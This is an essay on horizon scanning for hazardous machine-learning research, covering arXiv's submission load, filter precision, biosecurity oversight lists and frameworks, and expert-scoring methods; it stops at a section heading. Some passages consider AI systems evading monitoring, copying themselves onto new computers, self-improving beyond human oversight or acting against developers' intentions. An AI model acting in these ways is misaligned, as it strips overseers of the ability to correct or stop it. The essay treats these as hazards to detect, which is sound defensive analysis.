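# Horizon scanning for hazardous research directions in machine learning

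## What is horizon scanning, and why is machine learning hard to scan?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that few people have noticed yet and that could have large effects. Governments use it to prepare for new technologies, conservation scientists use it to look for new threats to wildlife, and biosecurity specialists use it to watch for laboratory methods that could help someone make a weapon. The US National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), adapting a definition from the OECD, describes it as a technique for detecting early signs of important developments by systematically examining threats and opportunities, with an emphasis on new technology. The report also warns that the terminology has never been settled. Some bodies call all structured thinking about the future "horizon scanning", while others call it "foresight" and treat scanning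 as the first stage.

The narrower sense of horizon scanning is the useful one for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Machine learning researchers publish mostly preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review, and they post most of them on one server, arXiv. A scanner in this field would look for hazardous research directions. A research direction is a line of work that many groups pursue across many papers, and it is hazardous if its success would make serious harm markedly easier or more likely.

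Horizon scanning comes before forecasting, monitoring and risk assessment, because it lists things that nobody had yet thought to forecast, monitor or assess. Forecasting puts a probability on an event that someone has already named, such as a model passing a given test by a given date. Monitoring tracks a known hazard, as a health agency does when it counts flu cases each week. Risk assessment estimates how likely a known hazard is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

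Horizon scanning is hard to separate from monitoring in practice. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish "exploratory" scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from "issue-centred" scanning, which looks for further signals that a known issue is really emerging. A working system probably needs both, since a single odd paper means little until other groups take up the idea.

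The distinction between horizon scanning and forecasting matters more, because it determines how to judge a scan. Experts who advised the National Academies committee thought a "hit rate" was the wrong measure, because a warning that prevents the harm looks like a mistake afterwards. They preferred to ask whether a scan made policymakers consider more issues or more options. Their point about successful warnings is fair, but scanners could also use it to excuse false alarms, since the harm doesn't occur in either case.

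### Four steps, and how each can fail

Any scanning system has to collect material, filter it, judge what is left, and pass a warning to someone who can act. The annual conservation scan that Wintle and colleagues describe does this slowly and on a small scale. About 25 experts read papers, reports and websites over several months, and each submits two to five issues. Anonymous scoring reduces these to a shortlist of about 30. Each participant then investigates about five issues, usually from outside their own specialism, and the group meets to debate them. A second round of private scoring leaves 15, which the group publishes.

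Collecting fails when material is paywalled, unpublished, or kept secret by a company. Filtering fails when a keyword search excludes an early paper because nobody yet connects its vocabulary with harm. Judging fails when the experts share a blind spot or go along with an emerging consensus. To counter this, researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) suggest secretly asking some participants to play devil's advocate. Passing on the warning fails when it reaches nobody with a duty to respond. Wintle and colleagues think this risk may be greater for scans that no policymaker asked for.

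These losses compound across the four steps. If each step kept 80% of true cases, independently of the others, only 41% would remain at the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A scanning system can therefore perform fairly well at every step and still miss most of the hazardous research it is meant to find.

### Lead time and Collingridge's dilemma

Suppose two doctoral students who study noise pollution post a preprint describing a model that can identify which of ten cities a one-minute street recording comes from. Hardly anyone outside acoustics reads it. Seven months later, another group, working with ecologists who map birdsong, releases a large public collection of recordings with exact coordinates. At month 15, a hearing-aid laboratory publishes a way to separate background sound from speech in a ten-second phone clip. At month 22, a hobbyist combines all three in a free program that can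 work out where a voice message was recorded to within a few streets. Emergency call centres and newsrooms adopt it. By month 34, newspapers report that violent former partners and at least one secret police force use it to find people in hiding.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the point at which the harm becomes possible or hard to prevent. In this story that point is month 22, when the free program appears. A scanner who raised the alarm over the coordinates at month 7 would have had 15 months of lead time, and one who waited for the hearing-aid paper would have had seven. Newspaper coverage came a year after the program appeared, too late to give any lead time.

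At month 7 the problem is easy to fix. The group could round its coordinates to the nearest ten kilometres, though this would make the birdsong maps somewhat less precise. But the scanner can tell them only that a toy that guesses cities might one day, combined with methods nobody has invented, locate a frightened person. At month 34 the danger is obvious, but copies of the program are on thousands of computers and ambulance dispatchers would strongly oppose its removal.

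In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when a technology can still be controlled, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge looked for ways to decide well while ignorant, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring choices that people can later correct. A stricter reading of his dilemma would make horizon scanning close to pointless, since any warning early enough to help would be too weak to act on. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may come from a class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet understands the technology itself. For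 example, the scanner at month 7 may well know what happened when people shared photographs that carried hidden coordinates, even if they know nothing about sound.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant, and when engineers could build precaution into a limited number of competently run systems, as in civil aviation. They struggled with newly identified causes of harm, with harms that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits machine learning well.

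In many of the successes, control came late but caught up. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before anyone controlled their emissions. According to the article, this counts as success only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible. A published method remains public, unlike old cars, which are eventually scrapped. arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent scholarly record and considers removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to license it, so it can intervene most easily between submission and announcement.

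### What arXiv receives, and what its moderators check

Rising submissions are already straining that interval. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts of submissions: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

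Those totals include physics, mathematics and other fields, but artificial intelligence has grown much faster than arXiv as a whole. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, wrote that submissions to cs.AI, its artificial intelligence category, grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, reported the sixfold rise for all of computer science. Avasthi's version fits the totals better. All of arXiv gained about 19,800 monthly submissions over the period, so unless other fields shrank, a category that grew sixfold must have started below 4,000 a month, and computer science was already well above that.

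Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Rejected papers count towards the total, according to Avasthi. The limit applies only to the person who submits, so large collaborations can get round it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the rule, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the policy by, but a scanner would be unwise to plan for fewer papers.

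Hundreds of volunteer experts look at these papers before they go public. arXiv's page for prospective recruits, *Volunteer Moderators*, describes the work as quick checks, typically perhaps ten papers a day in about ten minutes. Moderators check whether a paper is in the right subject category and is likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, they do nothing and the paper goes up.

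arXiv does not publicly ask its moderators to check whether a sound and original paper could help someone do serious harm. Its stated grounds for declining a paper include poor scholarship, lack of originality, plagiarism, offensive images and duplicated content, but not potential for harm. The list is not exhaustive and arXiv reserves the right to decline anything, so a moderator who noticed an alarming paper could presumably raise it, but noticing it would depend on luck and on what a person can spot in a minute.

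Preprint servers in biology and medicine do screen manuscripts for potential harm. At bioRxiv (2022), volunteer scientists consider whether posting a manuscript could harm the public, but the server's example, a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer, concerns misleading claims more than dangerous methods. medRxiv, the equivalent for health research, explicitly includes "dual-use research of concern" in its screening for material that could endanger the public. This is the biosecurity term for legitimate work that others could readily use to cause harm.

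So preprints can be screened for hazards before posting, at least at a smaller scale than arXiv's. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 52,713 English-language bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. arXiv now receives about that many papers in under six weeks.

Asking arXiv's existing moderators to screen for hazards as well looks unrealistic. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, told Gault that low-quality papers already take up so much of their time that good ones can wait days or weeks. Software would help, but it would need upkeep. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for catching unchecked AI text are hard to test and deploy because they go out of date quickly as AI changes and users react. A hazard filter would probably go out of date in the same way.

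Experts also cannot read every paper. Spending one minute on each arXiv submission from September 2026 would take about 670 hours. Spending an hour on each, a modest allowance for judging whether a paper could be misused, would take about 250 people working full time for a month. Any scan of arXiv therefore has to begin with triage, which means quickly picking out the papers that need expert reading.

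### Precision, recall and the base rate

If 10 of 1,000 papers are hazardous, the base rate (the share of papers that are hazardous) is 1%. A filter that flags 8 of those 10 has a recall (the share of hazardous papers it flags) of 80%. If it also flags one in ten of the 990 harmless papers, or 99, an expert has to read 107 papers to find the 8 hazardous ones. The filter's precision (the share of flagged papers that are hazardous) is then 8 in 107, or about 7.5%.

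Now give the same filter 1,000 papers of which 100 are hazardous:

| | 10 hazardous papers in 1,000 | 100 hazardous papers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 10% |
| Hazardous papers flagged | 8 | 80 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 99 | 90 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 7.5% | 47% |

The filter is no better in the right-hand column. It just has more to find. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless papers that the filter wrongly flags, then

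precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term of the denominator, the false alarms, is much larger than the first. In the left-hand column, raising recall to 100% lifts precision only to about 9%, while halving the false alarms lifts it to about 14%. It is therefore very important that a filter for rare papers wrongly flags few ordinary ones.

In the bioRxiv study, Sharma and colleagues searched 52,713 titles and abstracts for pathogen names, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent and flagged 232 on at least one of 17 criteria. If it flagged the rest at the same rate, it would flag around 550 papers, or 1% of the original 52,713.

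That 1% is not a reliable estimate of the base rate. The precision of the flags is unknown because no large group of human experts checked them. Recall is also unknown, because the keyword search may have discarded hazardous papers that used other words. The team tested 500 random discarded papers, and they scored close to zero, which is mildly reassuring. But language models also did that scoring, again from titles and abstracts alone, so the test could not detect a danger that appears only in the full text.

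### When no single paper is hazardous

These calculations all assume that the goal is to find individual hazardous papers, and the imaginary sound-location story shows the problem with that. A careful expert could read the noise-pollution preprint, the birdsong collection and the hearing-aid method and correctly judge each one harmless, because the ability to find a person in hiding exists only once someone combines them. A filter with perfect precision and recall for hazardous papers would have flagged nothing before month 22.

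Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about biology. They worry that a preprint could supply technical detail, a language model could adapt it for a reader with little training, and commercial DNA synthesis or an automated laboratory could make it usable. The danger of a preprint depends partly on which other tools are available, and these can change after a moderator has approved it.

The obvious response is to examine groups of papers. Wintle and colleagues describe scans that cluster separate signals so that weak pieces of evidence can be considered together. The same approach could work with research clusters, which are papers linked by their citations or text. Current publishing habits make this harder in at least two ways. In the announcement that Gault quotes, arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles, which spreads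 an advance over more documents. Since late 2025, arXiv has also required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before it accepts them. These papers describe a research direction as a whole, so the rule may delay some of the most useful reading for a scanner, even if it helps against spam.

Relying on clusters also reduces lead time, because a cluster can't be detected until several papers exist. The delay might be even longer in the sound-location story, because researchers in noise pollution, birdsong and hearing aids have little reason to cite one another or share a vocabulary. The three papers might not show up as a group until the hobbyist's program had combined them.

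## What makes a line of machine-learning research hazardous?

Anyone triaging 40,000 papers a month must first decide what counts as hazardous. "Could this help someone do harm?" is a poor test, because an imaginative reader can answer yes for almost any paper. Biologists have worked on better rules for more than twenty years and have produced two main kinds: lists of worrying experiments, and frameworks, which are sets of questions to ask about any new capability.

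### Biology's list of worrying experiments

In 2004 a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before they are carried out, or at least before they are published in full detail. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still contains a very similar list. The table pairs each entry in the Fink report with its nearest equivalent.

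| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effect of an immunisation |
| Confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Confer resistance to useful treatments or preventives |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Make an agent's effects more harmful |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Make an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to spread |
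| Change which hosts a pathogen infects | Change which hosts or tissues an agent infects |
| Evade diagnosis or detection | Evade detection (one entry with resistance to treatment) |
| Turn an agent or toxin into a weapon, for example by synthesising smallpox virus | Re-create an eradicated or extinct agent |
| No equivalent | Make a host population more susceptible |

The 2026 policy replaced the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern and the oversight described in documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Agencies are still implementing it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, is maintaining its hold on work it had already identified as potentially dangerous until it sets its own requirements,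 according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The policy's drafters call it a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The policy no longer relies on lists of particular organisms and now covers any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm people, animals or plants, or even spoil food and equipment. It keeps the list of outcomes, probably because that list doesn't mention techniques. Biologists developed CRISPR gene editing years after the Fink report, and the list needed no new entry for it, since a more transmissible virus is worrying however someone makes it.

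The consequences of matching an entry have changed much more. Fink's committee wanted a match to lead to discussion rather than a ban on an area of research, because weighing an experiment's risks against its benefits takes expert judgement case by case, and expertise in one field may not be enough to judge the relevance of a result in another. Under the 2026 policy, a match rules out federal funding if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Work that might match goes to an independent review body. Scientists must assess their own projects, and those who fail to recognise and report a prohibited result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

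Vague wording therefore causes problems. The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, promises "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the wording could make matters less clear, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to hold back work on infectious disease, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A project counts as potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and two virologists could easily disagree about that.

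A scanner can use a looser definition of hazardous research than a funder can, because a scanner's false alarm takes an hour of an expert's time, while a funder's can lose a laboratory its grant. The definition still can't be too loose, because looser wording flags more harmless papers and so lowers precision.

### Biology's framework of questions

The US Department of Defense asked for something more flexible, and the result was the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). Synthetic biology is the engineering of organisms, including ones not found in nature. The report says that strategies based on lists of agents will be insufficient for managing its risks, and offers four factors for comparing capabilities:

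- **Usability of the technology:** how easy it is to use, how fast it is developing, what barriers remain, and what it makes possible in combination with other technologies.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether someone could produce and deliver it, how many people it could hurt, and how predictable the results would be.
- **Requirements of actors:** how much expertise, money, equipment and organisation an attacker would need.
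- **Potential for mitigation:** how well defenders could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and deal with its consequences.

The committee applied these factors to capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus from its genetic sequence, rather than to single technologies. It reasoned that technologies are not inherently harmful, and that creating a worrying capability usually takes several of them. The same reasoning applies to the three harmless papers in the sound-location story.

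The National Academies committee considered four factors one at a time, placing each capability on a scale from low to high relative to those already placed. It used no numerical scores or weights, partly because the factors overlap. Members then made an overall judgement that could not be calculated from the four placements. This made agreement easier, but another committee following the same procedure might reach a different answer. A relative ranking also can't show whether the worst capability on the list is bad in absolute terms.

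The results show why several factors are needed. Re-creating known viruses ranked near the top because the technology was already so usable. Engineering microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the human body ranked alongside it because the approach was so novel that existing defences might not work. Human gene drives, which spread a genetic change from parents to children, ranked last because an attacker would have to wait for generations of people to have children.

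For a horizon scanner, the most useful part of the report may be its table of bottlenecks. For each capability, the committee listed what was holding it back and which developments would remove the obstacle. One obstacle to re-creating viruses was "booting", or getting a synthesised genome to produce live virus, so the committee advised watching for demonstrations of it. With such a table, a scanner can recognise an important paper that never mentions harm.

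### What exists for machine learning

Both of these rules were written mainly with misuse in mind, where a person deliberately uses a tool to hurt others. Machine learning can also lead to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot easily correct or stop it. A third kind of harm occurs when millions of individually acceptable uses add up to a problem for society, such as widespread unemployment or public information that nobody can trust.

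Horizon scanners need different evidence for misuse, loss of control, and harm that builds up across society. Misuse becomes more likely as a method gets cheaper and easier to use, so scanners should consider what a malicious person with modest resources could do with it. Loss of control can happen without malice, and the worst case might come from a well-funded company with good intentions. Harm that builds up across society depends on how many people adopt a technology, which is hard to judge from a research paper.

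*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest catalogue of these harms. By March 2025 it contained 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Malicious use makes up 16% of the entries, socioeconomic and environmental harm 19%, and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones 7%. These percentages measure how often people have listed a risk, which may have little to do with how likely it is.

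The repository is useful for finding blind spots, because the average classification mentions only eight of the 24 subdomains and a scanner who relied on a single classification would probably overlook most of them. It is less useful for deciding which papers to flag. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm, but its description sets no threshold for how much a paper must contribute to belong there.

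Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, come closer to analysing research itself. They are concerned with existential risks, meaning those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and they borrow a formula from safety engineering:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The multiplication signs only mean that the terms interact. For a chemical plant, using safer chemicals reduces the hazard, building far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. An extended version of the formula divides by the ability to cope afterwards, which the paper says may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. The paper also describes eight speculative hazards, including weaponisation, deception, power-seeking and the gradual loss of human know-how.

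Hendrycks and Mazeika argue against demanding a direct causal story from a piece of research to a particular accident, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as competitive pressure or a weak safety culture. Their point about accidents is sound, but it makes hazardous research hard to single out, because almost every paper that improves AI contributes indirectly to something on the list. The "X-Risk Sheets" at the end of their paper don't solve this, since they are meant to help safety researchers analyse their own work, not to help an outsider sort through everyone's.

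Newer rubrics tend to score things other than machine-learning research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) assesses how much help finished language models would give someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues applied their 17 criteria to biology papers on bioRxiv.

### Do the biological rules transfer?

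Some researchers think machine learning should learn from biology. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points to biosecurity's experience with access controls, publication norms and responsible research cultures. These measures help manage hazards that someone has already recognised, but recognising them is the harder problem for a scanner. At workshops described in the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), speakers said that even in the life sciences, current frameworks concentrate on pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms, and fit other biotechnology poorly.

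The Fink list is easy to adapt to machine learning. "Make a vaccine ineffective" could become "defeat a model's safeguards". "Evade detection" could cover methods that help a misbehaving AI system avoid monitoring, and "increase transmissibility" could cover systems that copy themselves onto new computers. These are sensible things to look for, but the first entry would also flag much of the work of safety researchers, who routinely publish attacks on safeguards so that developers can fix them.

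In biology, even vaccine research can be hazardous, but the list of hazardous experiments applies only to work with agents that can cause harm. Machine learning has no equivalent of a dangerous organism. An attack tested on a small, harmless model may also work on a powerful one, so people scanning for hazardous research can't dismiss a paper just because the model it tested was harmless.

The generality of machine learning is a bigger obstacle. A way to train any model with half the computing power would help people who build translation software, cancer screening tools and automated hacking tools. It would match nothing on a Fink-style list, because it isn't aimed at any particular outcome, yet it might matter more than a dozen papers that do match.

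The 2018 framework handles general methods better, but it assumes that expertise and equipment will hold most attackers back. In biology this has often been true. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes specialised expertise and hands-on laboratory skill as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. In machine learning, authors often release code with the paper, and a stranger can run it the same day. But a method that is useful only in an enormous training run is still out of reach for most people, even if the code is public.

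One result can serve both safety and capability. A technique that makes a model better at following instructions reduces accidents but also makes the model more useful to a fraudster. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and they recommend looking at the balance between safety and general capabilities. A scanner who sorted papers by their stated aims would miss this overlap.

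The framework therefore suits machine learning better than the list does, though it needs some changes. Its questions about ease of use, remaining barriers and combinations with other technologies apply almost unchanged. "Usability as a weapon" has to become a broader criterion, such as the severity of harm through misuse, loss of control or gradual social damage. A short list of outcomes is still useful for the first pass, because software can check thousands of abstracts against it, while applying the framework takes experts and time.

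The bottleneck table carries over best to other cases. In the sound-location story, a scanner could have noted at month 7 that the missing piece was a way to separate background noise from speech in a short clip. The hearing-aid paper at month 15 would then have stood out, even though nothing in it concerned location.

### Does the hazard lie in papers or in systems?

A sceptic could object that research is the wrong place to look for hazards, because a paper on its own does no harm. Harm comes from a trained model that people have connected to tools, data and users. The definitions in the National Academies workshop proceedings partly support this view, because they treat a hazard as a risk only once something is exposed to it. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks in their repository arise after a model has been deployed and only 13% before.

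The US government draws a similar line in biology. Its 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House plans to form a group to monitor computational advances where biology and AI meet.

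The repository's figures are weaker evidence than they look because they record when a risk occurs, and its cause may be much older. For example, a bridge that collapses after it opens may have been badly designed.

There is also good evidence that methods strongly affect what finished systems can do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute, the computation used to train a model. It found that, because of better software, developers each year need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 36), which would bring it within reach of many more groups.

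This answers the strong form of the objection, but it doesn't show that scanning arXiv would catch the methods that matter, because Epoch AI's estimate covers software improvements in general, including any that companies kept private. Part of the objection still holds. A flag on a research direction is a prediction about systems that other people could build with it, so whoever raises the flag should be able to say which systems and which people.

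### Scoring two research directions

Two hypothetical scorers, Ruth and Daniel, both experienced, assess two directions. The first is the use of AI systems to do AI research. The second is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs or behaviour that differ from the normal pattern. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it as their running example of safety research. Each score runs from 1 (little concern) to 5 (great concern), so a 5 for reversibility means the harm would be very hard to undo, and a 5 for defensive value means the work offers defenders almost nothing.

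| | AI doing AI research: Ruth | AI doing AI research: Daniel | Anomaly detection: Ruth | Anomaly detection: Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Novelty | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Defensive value | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Their largest disagreements concern AI research. Ruth fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, until people can no longer keep up. She can point to fast progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one benchmark, AI systems went from reproducing results about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test 15 months later. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

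Daniel accepts those figures but doubts that they show a feedback loop. He might cite Todd, who suggests more ordinary explanations for a recent jump in Anthropic's results in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The company had been behind on one index and may have caught up, or it may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't keep repeating. Daniel also expects a shortage of compute to slow automated researchers, and thinks a company could switch them off. Ruth replies that nobody can switch off a copied model or withdraw a published method.

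Ruth and Daniel interpret novelty differently. Ruth means that the harm would be unlike anything people have dealt with before. Daniel means that leading companies already discuss the direction openly, so a horizon scanner would add little by pointing it out. They also have different users in mind when they judge ease of use. Ruth is thinking of anyone who can rent a capable model, while Daniel is thinking of the few companies that could train a better one with its help.

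They are much closer on anomaly detection. Both consider it old, easy to use and valuable to defenders. Ruth gives it a 2 for severity because a government could use it to pick out unusual behaviour in a crowd.

With a flagging threshold of 15 points, Ruth would flag AI research and Daniel would flag nothing, yet both rank AI research above anomaly detection. This suggests the 2018 committee was wise to compare capabilities with one another rather than score them absolutely, although a scanner with limited expert time still has to set a cutoff.

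Adding up the scores creates another problem. If Daniel counted ease of use three times, anomaly detection would outscore AI research 17 to 16, just because anyone can run it. Ease of use makes a severe harm more likely, but it shouldn't make a trivial one look dangerous. It would be better to judge severity first and score the other criteria only for directions that could do serious damage. Scorers should also write down their reasons. Better evidence about feedback loops could bring Ruth and Daniel closer on severity, but they will keep disagreeing about novelty until someone defines it.

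## How do biosecurity researchers scan the horizon, and how often are they right?

A scanning system shouldn't depend on a single scorer, because one experienced scorer might give a research direction 21 points and another might give it 12. Biosecurity researchers handle such disagreements with structured expert elicitation, in which experts judge privately, discuss their reasons and judge again before an organiser combines the scores.

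### From Delphi to IDEA

The best-known form of structured expert elicitation is the Delphi method. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for questions on which nobody had numbers, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. Panel members don't have to meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone, then a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. CSER adds that people with extreme answers have to justify them. Everyone can then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle, the panel agrees, or the organiser reaches a preset limit, according to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*.

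Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative member. But a classic Delphi also pushes the panel towards agreement, which is a drawback for horizon scanning because the first person to notice something new is almost by definition an outlier.

In the newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants don't try to reach consensus. They research the issues, discuss them directly, usually in a workshop, and then score them privately. The organiser averages the scores.

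### The 2020 bioengineering scan, step by step

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes an IDEA exercise from start to finish. Six experts recruited a group of 38 from six continents, balancing plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity. About half the group had taken part in a similar scan three years earlier. The organisers asked each person for two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact".

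Issues can also be compared only if they are similarly broad. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), who ran the earlier scan, explain in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" tends to outscore a specific one because it contains many smaller issues, yet it is too vague to act on. They therefore gave participants an example framed at five levels, from dual-use research in general (Level 1) to a single symposium about pausing gain-of-function research (Level 5), which involves experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities. They wanted issues at about Level 3, such as the changing regulation of those experiments. In the sound-location story, Level 1 might be "AI and privacy", Level 3 "models that can tell where someone made a recording", and Level 5 the noise-pollution preprint.

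After merging duplicates, the 2020 organisers had 83 issues. Participants spent about three weeks scoring them out of 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and impact combined, with no ties allowed. They also recorded whether they had heard of each issue before.

Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted every score to a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that person's scores.

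The standard deviation measures how widely a person spreads their scores. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel, the two imaginary scorers, each score three issues:

| Issue | Ruth | Daniel | Average score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 850 | 400 | 625 | 0.61 |
| C | 800 | 250 | 525 | −0.61 |

C ranks above A on raw averages because Daniel spreads his scores three times as widely as Ruth, which gives him three times the influence. Z-scores give them equal influence, and A then ranks above C.

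Averaging can also hide disagreement. In the example, issue A is Ruth's top choice and Daniel's bottom one, but its average of 0 looks like mild interest from both. Z-scores remove how high each person scores overall, so a panel that found every issue alarming could produce the same list as one that found them all trivial.

Kemp and colleagues kept the 41 issues with the highest average z-scores. They considered asking for separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit. That is probably right for a general scan, but it seems a mistake for a scan of hazards, since an unlikely catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance could end up with the same score. A serious danger could also drop off the list just because most of the panel already knew about it.

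The organisers then gave each shortlisted issue to at least two "cynics", who researched it in more depth. At least three people, including the proposer, therefore knew each subject when the group met in Cambridge in October 2019. Only 25 of the 38 could attend. They discussed each issue for about ten minutes, which took nearly seven hours in all, and proposers had to stay quiet until three other people had spoken. Everyone then scored the issues again anonymously, and the top 20 became the final list. The organisers published it without a ranking, to avoid suggesting more precision than they had.

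Discussion seems to have changed the ranking a lot. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked. But a third of the original scorers were missing from the second round, which may explain some of the change, and nobody can tell yet whether the new ranking was better than the old one.

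The organisers also secretly appointed four devil's advocates, two to propose more speculative issues and two to resist the dominant view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final list. This result is promising, but the sample is very small. If the final 20 had been chosen at random, at least four of the nine would have made the list about one time in seven.

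On average, 69% of the participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the intended readers include policymakers who know much less about bioengineering. But it suggests that the method is better for telling outsiders what specialists have begun to discuss than for finding what specialists have missed.

### What changed between 2017 and 2020

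The 2017 scan was smaller. Its 27 participants, all from Britain and the United States, cut 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. They could rescue an issue that was about to be eliminated, and did so twice. The people who researched each shortlisted issue were generally not experts in it.

The two lists of 20 issues were very different. The table pairs some issues that reappeared in a changed form and includes a few that appeared on only one list.

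| 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|
| 3D-printed body parts | Replacement organs from engineered pigs |
| New makers disrupt the drug industry | Distributed drug development and manufacturing |
| Accelerating research by defence agencies | Malicious use of advanced neurochemistry |
| New approaches to gene drives | Gene drives in agriculture |
| Human genome editing | No close equivalent |
| Corporate espionage and biocrime | No close equivalent |
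| No close equivalent | Philanthropists shaping research agendas |
| No close equivalent | Crops for changing climates |

Kemp and colleagues suggest three causes: they had defined bioengineering more broadly, half of the participants were new, and research had moved on. The broader definition mattered in at least one case. In 2017, participants voted brain–machine interfaces off the final list as out of scope, but in 2020, probes that mimic neurons and could add new senses made the top 20.

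The other two causes are harder to separate, because the organisers changed the panel while the science was also changing. If the lists differ because the science changed, the method is tracking real developments. But if the cause was the arrival of 19 new people, another panel in the same year might have produced a different list, and a hazard could be missed because of who happened to be recruited. Having two panels work separately on the same question would help to show which cause mattered more.

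### WHO's scan and a group Delphi

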